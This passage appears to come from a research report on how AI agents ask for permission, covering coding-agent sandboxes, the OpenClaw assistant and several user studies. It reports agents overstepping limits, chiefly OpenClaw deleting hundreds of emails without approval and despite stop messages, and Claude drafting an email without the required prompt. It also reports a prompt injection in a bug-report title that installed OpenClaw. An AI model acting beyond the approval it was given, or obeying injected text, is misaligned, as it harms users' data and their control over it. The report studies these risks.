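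Other makers chose different defaults. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* compared six products and found that Codex, Cursor and OpenCode let the agent's built-in tools change project files without asking, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked first. Only Codex and Cursor sandboxed shell commands by default. Even with the sandbox on, a command that failed inside it could trigger a prompt to rerun it outside, and repeated prompts led some users to turn the sandbox off.

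In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that automated review is better than asking people to click OK every few steps, but pointed out that it had still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. In the experiment, 116 commands got past automated review and 910 got past the testers. At those rates, an agent under automated review would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous actions as one under human review for the same number to get through. That margin is wide, but agents that no longer stop to ask can also do much more, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for the change. For people who used to run Claude Code with its checks off, any review is an improvement.

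Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. A miss rate measured on planted commands is a poor guide to that risk, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 attack scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with the permission checks off, fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the test could show very little about what automated review adds.

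Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and he described one attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode does not eliminate risk and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Willison would rather find a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This is close to McGraw and Felten's argument for the sandbox. It has a similar drawback, because an agent denied access to a company's live database to prevent damage also cannot repair it.

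## Personal AI assistants and the access people give them

A coding agent usually works inside one project folder, but a personal assistant is of little use without access to its user's email, calendar and accounts. People therefore make the biggest permission decision when they set it up, before it has asked to do anything. The best-documented example is OpenClaw, a free, open-source assistant that the software engineer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It spread quickly in early 2026. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had more than 370,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by August 2026, although a star is a bookmark and doesn't show that someone uses the program.

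### What users handed over

OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. According to *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), it can run shell commands, browse the web, read and write files, and send messages through email, WhatsApp and Telegram.

Some users gave their assistant access to nearly everything they had. According to Epsilla's *Productivity Porn*, a software company's critical blog post, an enthusiast named Brandon Wang gave the assistant access to his bank accounts, text messages, login codes, photos and private documents. He admits, in a passage quoted in the Hacker News thread *A sane but bull case on Clawdbot / OpenClaw*, that the assistant could in theory drain his bank account and that this still makes him uncomfortable. His essay, *A sane but extremely bull case on OpenClaw (Clawdbot)*, lists running it "with unlimited permissions" on one's main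 computer among the things that make no sense. A user quoted in Composio's *OpenClaw is a Security Nightmare Dressed Up as a Daydream* describes the decision as a trade, accepting the risks of prompt injection, model errors and configuration mistakes in place of the risks of trusting a human helper.

These people were weighing costs and benefits much as Herley says users do, though few of them can have known how likely a serious loss was. They also write essays about their software, so they may not be typical users. Ma and colleagues looked at a larger group, using a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts in which people described their own use of OpenClaw between January and April 2026. They report that users kept giving the agent access to more things. One user was getting it a phone number and "access to a debit card with access to capital".

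That finding is weaker than the sample size suggests, because it comes from a close reading of about 40 excerpts, all from posts about what the agent could do on its own, where enthusiasm is to be expected. The full set of classified posts provides a rough check. About a tenth were mainly about security, privacy and control over access, and in more than half of those the writer described the protection as missing or under threat.

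An assistant becomes more appealing as it gets more access, because each new account adds tasks it can do, alone or in combination with the others. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw as most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life. In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), Georgetown researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer says that more access makes such systems "more fun and interesting" and also more dangerous. A sandboxed applet in 1999 could show the dancing pigs without touching the user's files, but an assistant needs access to the user's inbox to sort it.

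An agent's access also tends to be broader than a single task requires. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a reply to one email. The agent may also be able to read the rest of the mailbox, the contacts, the calendar and local files, which the user may never have decided to share.

### Choices, defaults and faults

In January 2026, security researchers began finding OpenClaw control panels that anyone on the internet could reach. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests systems by attacking them, warned that an intruder could use a badly configured panel to read stored passwords and months of private messages, and to change what the owner saw. Modat, a security firm, found 635 reachable panels, while HackingPassion, a security blog, reports that O'Reilly found more than 1,800. A reachable panel may still require a login. Eight of the panels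 O'Reilly found were completely open, 47 had working authentication, and the rest were somewhere in between.

Carelessness explains only some of this. OpenClaw automatically trusted connections from the computer it ran on. Many owners had put it behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives outside requests and passes them on, and this made strangers' requests look local. Tenable, another security firm, lists this login bypass as a software flaw, separately from panels that users had left online without a password. Affected owners could have believed the login worked. Bitdefender adds that many installations were properly secured.

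Skills, the add-ons that let OpenClaw use other services, are closer to the ActiveX controls of 1999. Strangers write them and users choose to install them. Tenable reports that a search of the public collection found a few hundred malicious ones. Other people got OpenClaw without agreeing to it. Krebs on Security describes an attack on the coding assistant Cline in which a prompt injection in the title of a bug report led to OpenClaw being installed, with full system access, on thousands of machines.

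OpenClaw's *Security* documentation warns that no setup is perfectly secure and advises users to start with the smallest access. The default settings have not always followed that advice. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of a report in The Register. ClawBeat's *I Gave OpenClaw Access to My Mac* (2026) summarises a test from the next month. A new installation accepted connections only from the same computer but let the agent run commands there without asking, so anyone who kept those settings gave it full access without answering a permission prompt.

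### The inbox that OpenClaw deleted

Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told the AI agent OpenClaw to look at her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she approved. This had worked well on a small test inbox, but when she tried it on her real one in February 2026, the agent began deleting messages without her approval.

Willison (2026) reproduces her explanation and describes her screenshot. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation so that it fits within what the model can process at once. Her instruction was lost during compaction. She sent four messages in about three minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but the deletions continued until she ran to the computer and shut the agent down. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw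 AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were lost.

The agent never gave Yue a chance to approve or refuse, so the usual explanations for a careless click don't apply. She had chosen to connect her real inbox, but the condition she set was only text in the conversation, and nothing outside the model enforced it. A connection that could read mail but not delete it would have been enough for the suggestions she wanted, and it would have prevented deletions even if the model forgot her condition.

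### An experiment with standing rules

One remedy is to let people set such limits themselves, as standing rules that software enforces. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared this with two alternatives. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the participants had assigned, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks.

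One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had sorted the actions beforehand. It let eight run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Unlike the automated review in Claude Code, this model could not block actions. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and opening private information.

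| | Approved each action | Model handled some | Set standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Approved when asked: call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Approved when asked: read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
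| Approved when asked: read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The group with rules blocked the least overreach. After correction for multiple comparisons, its difference from the group that had to approve every action remained statistically reliable, but its difference from the model-assisted group did not. People with rules saw fewer prompts but did not reliably save time.

Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt, 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". The group faced 245 chances for overreach. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants decided the other 199 themselves and approved 133. If they had approved at the same rate as the people who saw every action, the group would have blocked about 61 percent of overreach, slightly more than anyone did. The protection was therefore weak mostly because of how participants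 answered the prompts.

It is unclear why they approved so much. People who chose "never" got no prompts for that kind of action, so those who did get prompts may have been more permissive to begin with. That can't be the whole explanation for private messages, because the assistant read the messages of 19 of all 35 people in the group (54 percent), whatever rule they chose, compared with 35 percent among people who approved each action.

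Approval fatigue is an unlikely cause too, since people with rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved everything. The requests were not hard to read either. "Read your private messages" is much plainer than a shell command, which may help explain why these participants refused far more often than Anthropic's 1,053 testers. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already been careful, but Yan's experiment cannot show this.

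### Useful extras

Yan counts an action as overreach if the task did not require it, even if the participant wanted it. By that standard, everyone in the rules group who let the assistant call the airport failed to block overreach, though many of them probably thought the call was a good idea. A person who accepts $12 travel insurance from an assistant may want the insurance, in which case blocking it would not help her.

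Yan also asked participants beforehand what they would want in similar situations. The group with rules did not do reliably worse than the model-assisted group when measured against those answers. So much of the gap in blocked overreach may reflect what people were happy to accept.

But some approvals contradicted what people had said earlier. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group had to decide during the day on a kind of action they had said beforehand the assistant should never take. They approved it in 24 of those cases. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or given in because the request looked helpful. In either case, a "never" rule would have enforced their earlier answer, but they had chosen "ask".

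"Ask" was still a reasonable choice for someone who could not foresee the day's requests. "Never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. Private information was the exception, because both actions of that kind were overreach and a "never" rule would not have blocked anything required, but participants could not have known that. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to familiar recipients and asking about new ones.

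The results call for some caution because 19 of the 35 people in the rules group were not randomly assigned. Yan added them to that group alone after first assigning people at random. Excluding them widens the gap, putting the rules group 25 percentage points below the group that approved everything, but leaves only 16 people with rules. The whole day was also fictional, which made it easier to let an assistant read private messages because there were no real messages to expose.

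Another difficulty is that a real product's software would have to work out which actions a rule covers. Yan tested a model that sorted tools into categories by reading their descriptions. A simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked.

### What products let users decide

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (which works on files on the user's computer), ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. The proposals mostly aimed to require little effort from users, state rules precisely, and enforce them with ordinary code that gives the same answer every time, but none fully achieved all three.

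The commercial agents, which Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026, tended either to ask for approval constantly or to act without asking. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to give approval in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking.

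Michael and Roesner watched the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". A model had apparently inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. A draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting had good reason to expect a prompt.

Some permissions were also hard to take back. Once a user had let Claude Cowork read or delete files in a folder, that session kept the permission, even if the user reopened it much later. New sessions started without it, but Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw it from the old one except by using the operating system's own controls or uninstalling the app. Testers of another assistant, Instinct, complained that it kept summarising their inboxes after they had disconnected them, according to ClawBeat's *Instinct’s powerful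 AI assistant is raising privacy and security concerns* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. Granting access to try out an assistant is a much bigger decision if the user cannot reverse it.

### Predicting the answer

If people dislike constant questions and rarely commit to firm rules, software might learn to answer for them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to each make 20 decisions about sharing data with an imagined assistant. Participants could answer "always", "yes, but ask next time", "no, but ask next time" or "never". A system then predicted each person's decisions by combining their earlier answers with those of similar people.

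It predicted 85.1 percent of decisions correctly, and 94.4 percent when it answered only the ones it was most confident about. Without any history of a person's choices, its accuracy fell to 66.9 percent, but answers from one to four earlier tasks improved it considerably. At 85 percent accuracy, an assistant that made 20 such decisions a day would get about three wrong.

Even a correct prediction can reproduce a poor decision. A quarter of the questions included data that the task did not need, and only 3 percent of participants never shared any of it. When participants wrongly believed that unnecessary data was needed, they agreed to share it about 78 percent of the time, compared with about 38 percent when they recognised that it wasn't. Much of the oversharing therefore seems to come from an inability to judge what a task needs, and a system trained on these answers would learn to overshare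 too. Telling people which data a task needs might help them more than predicting their choices.
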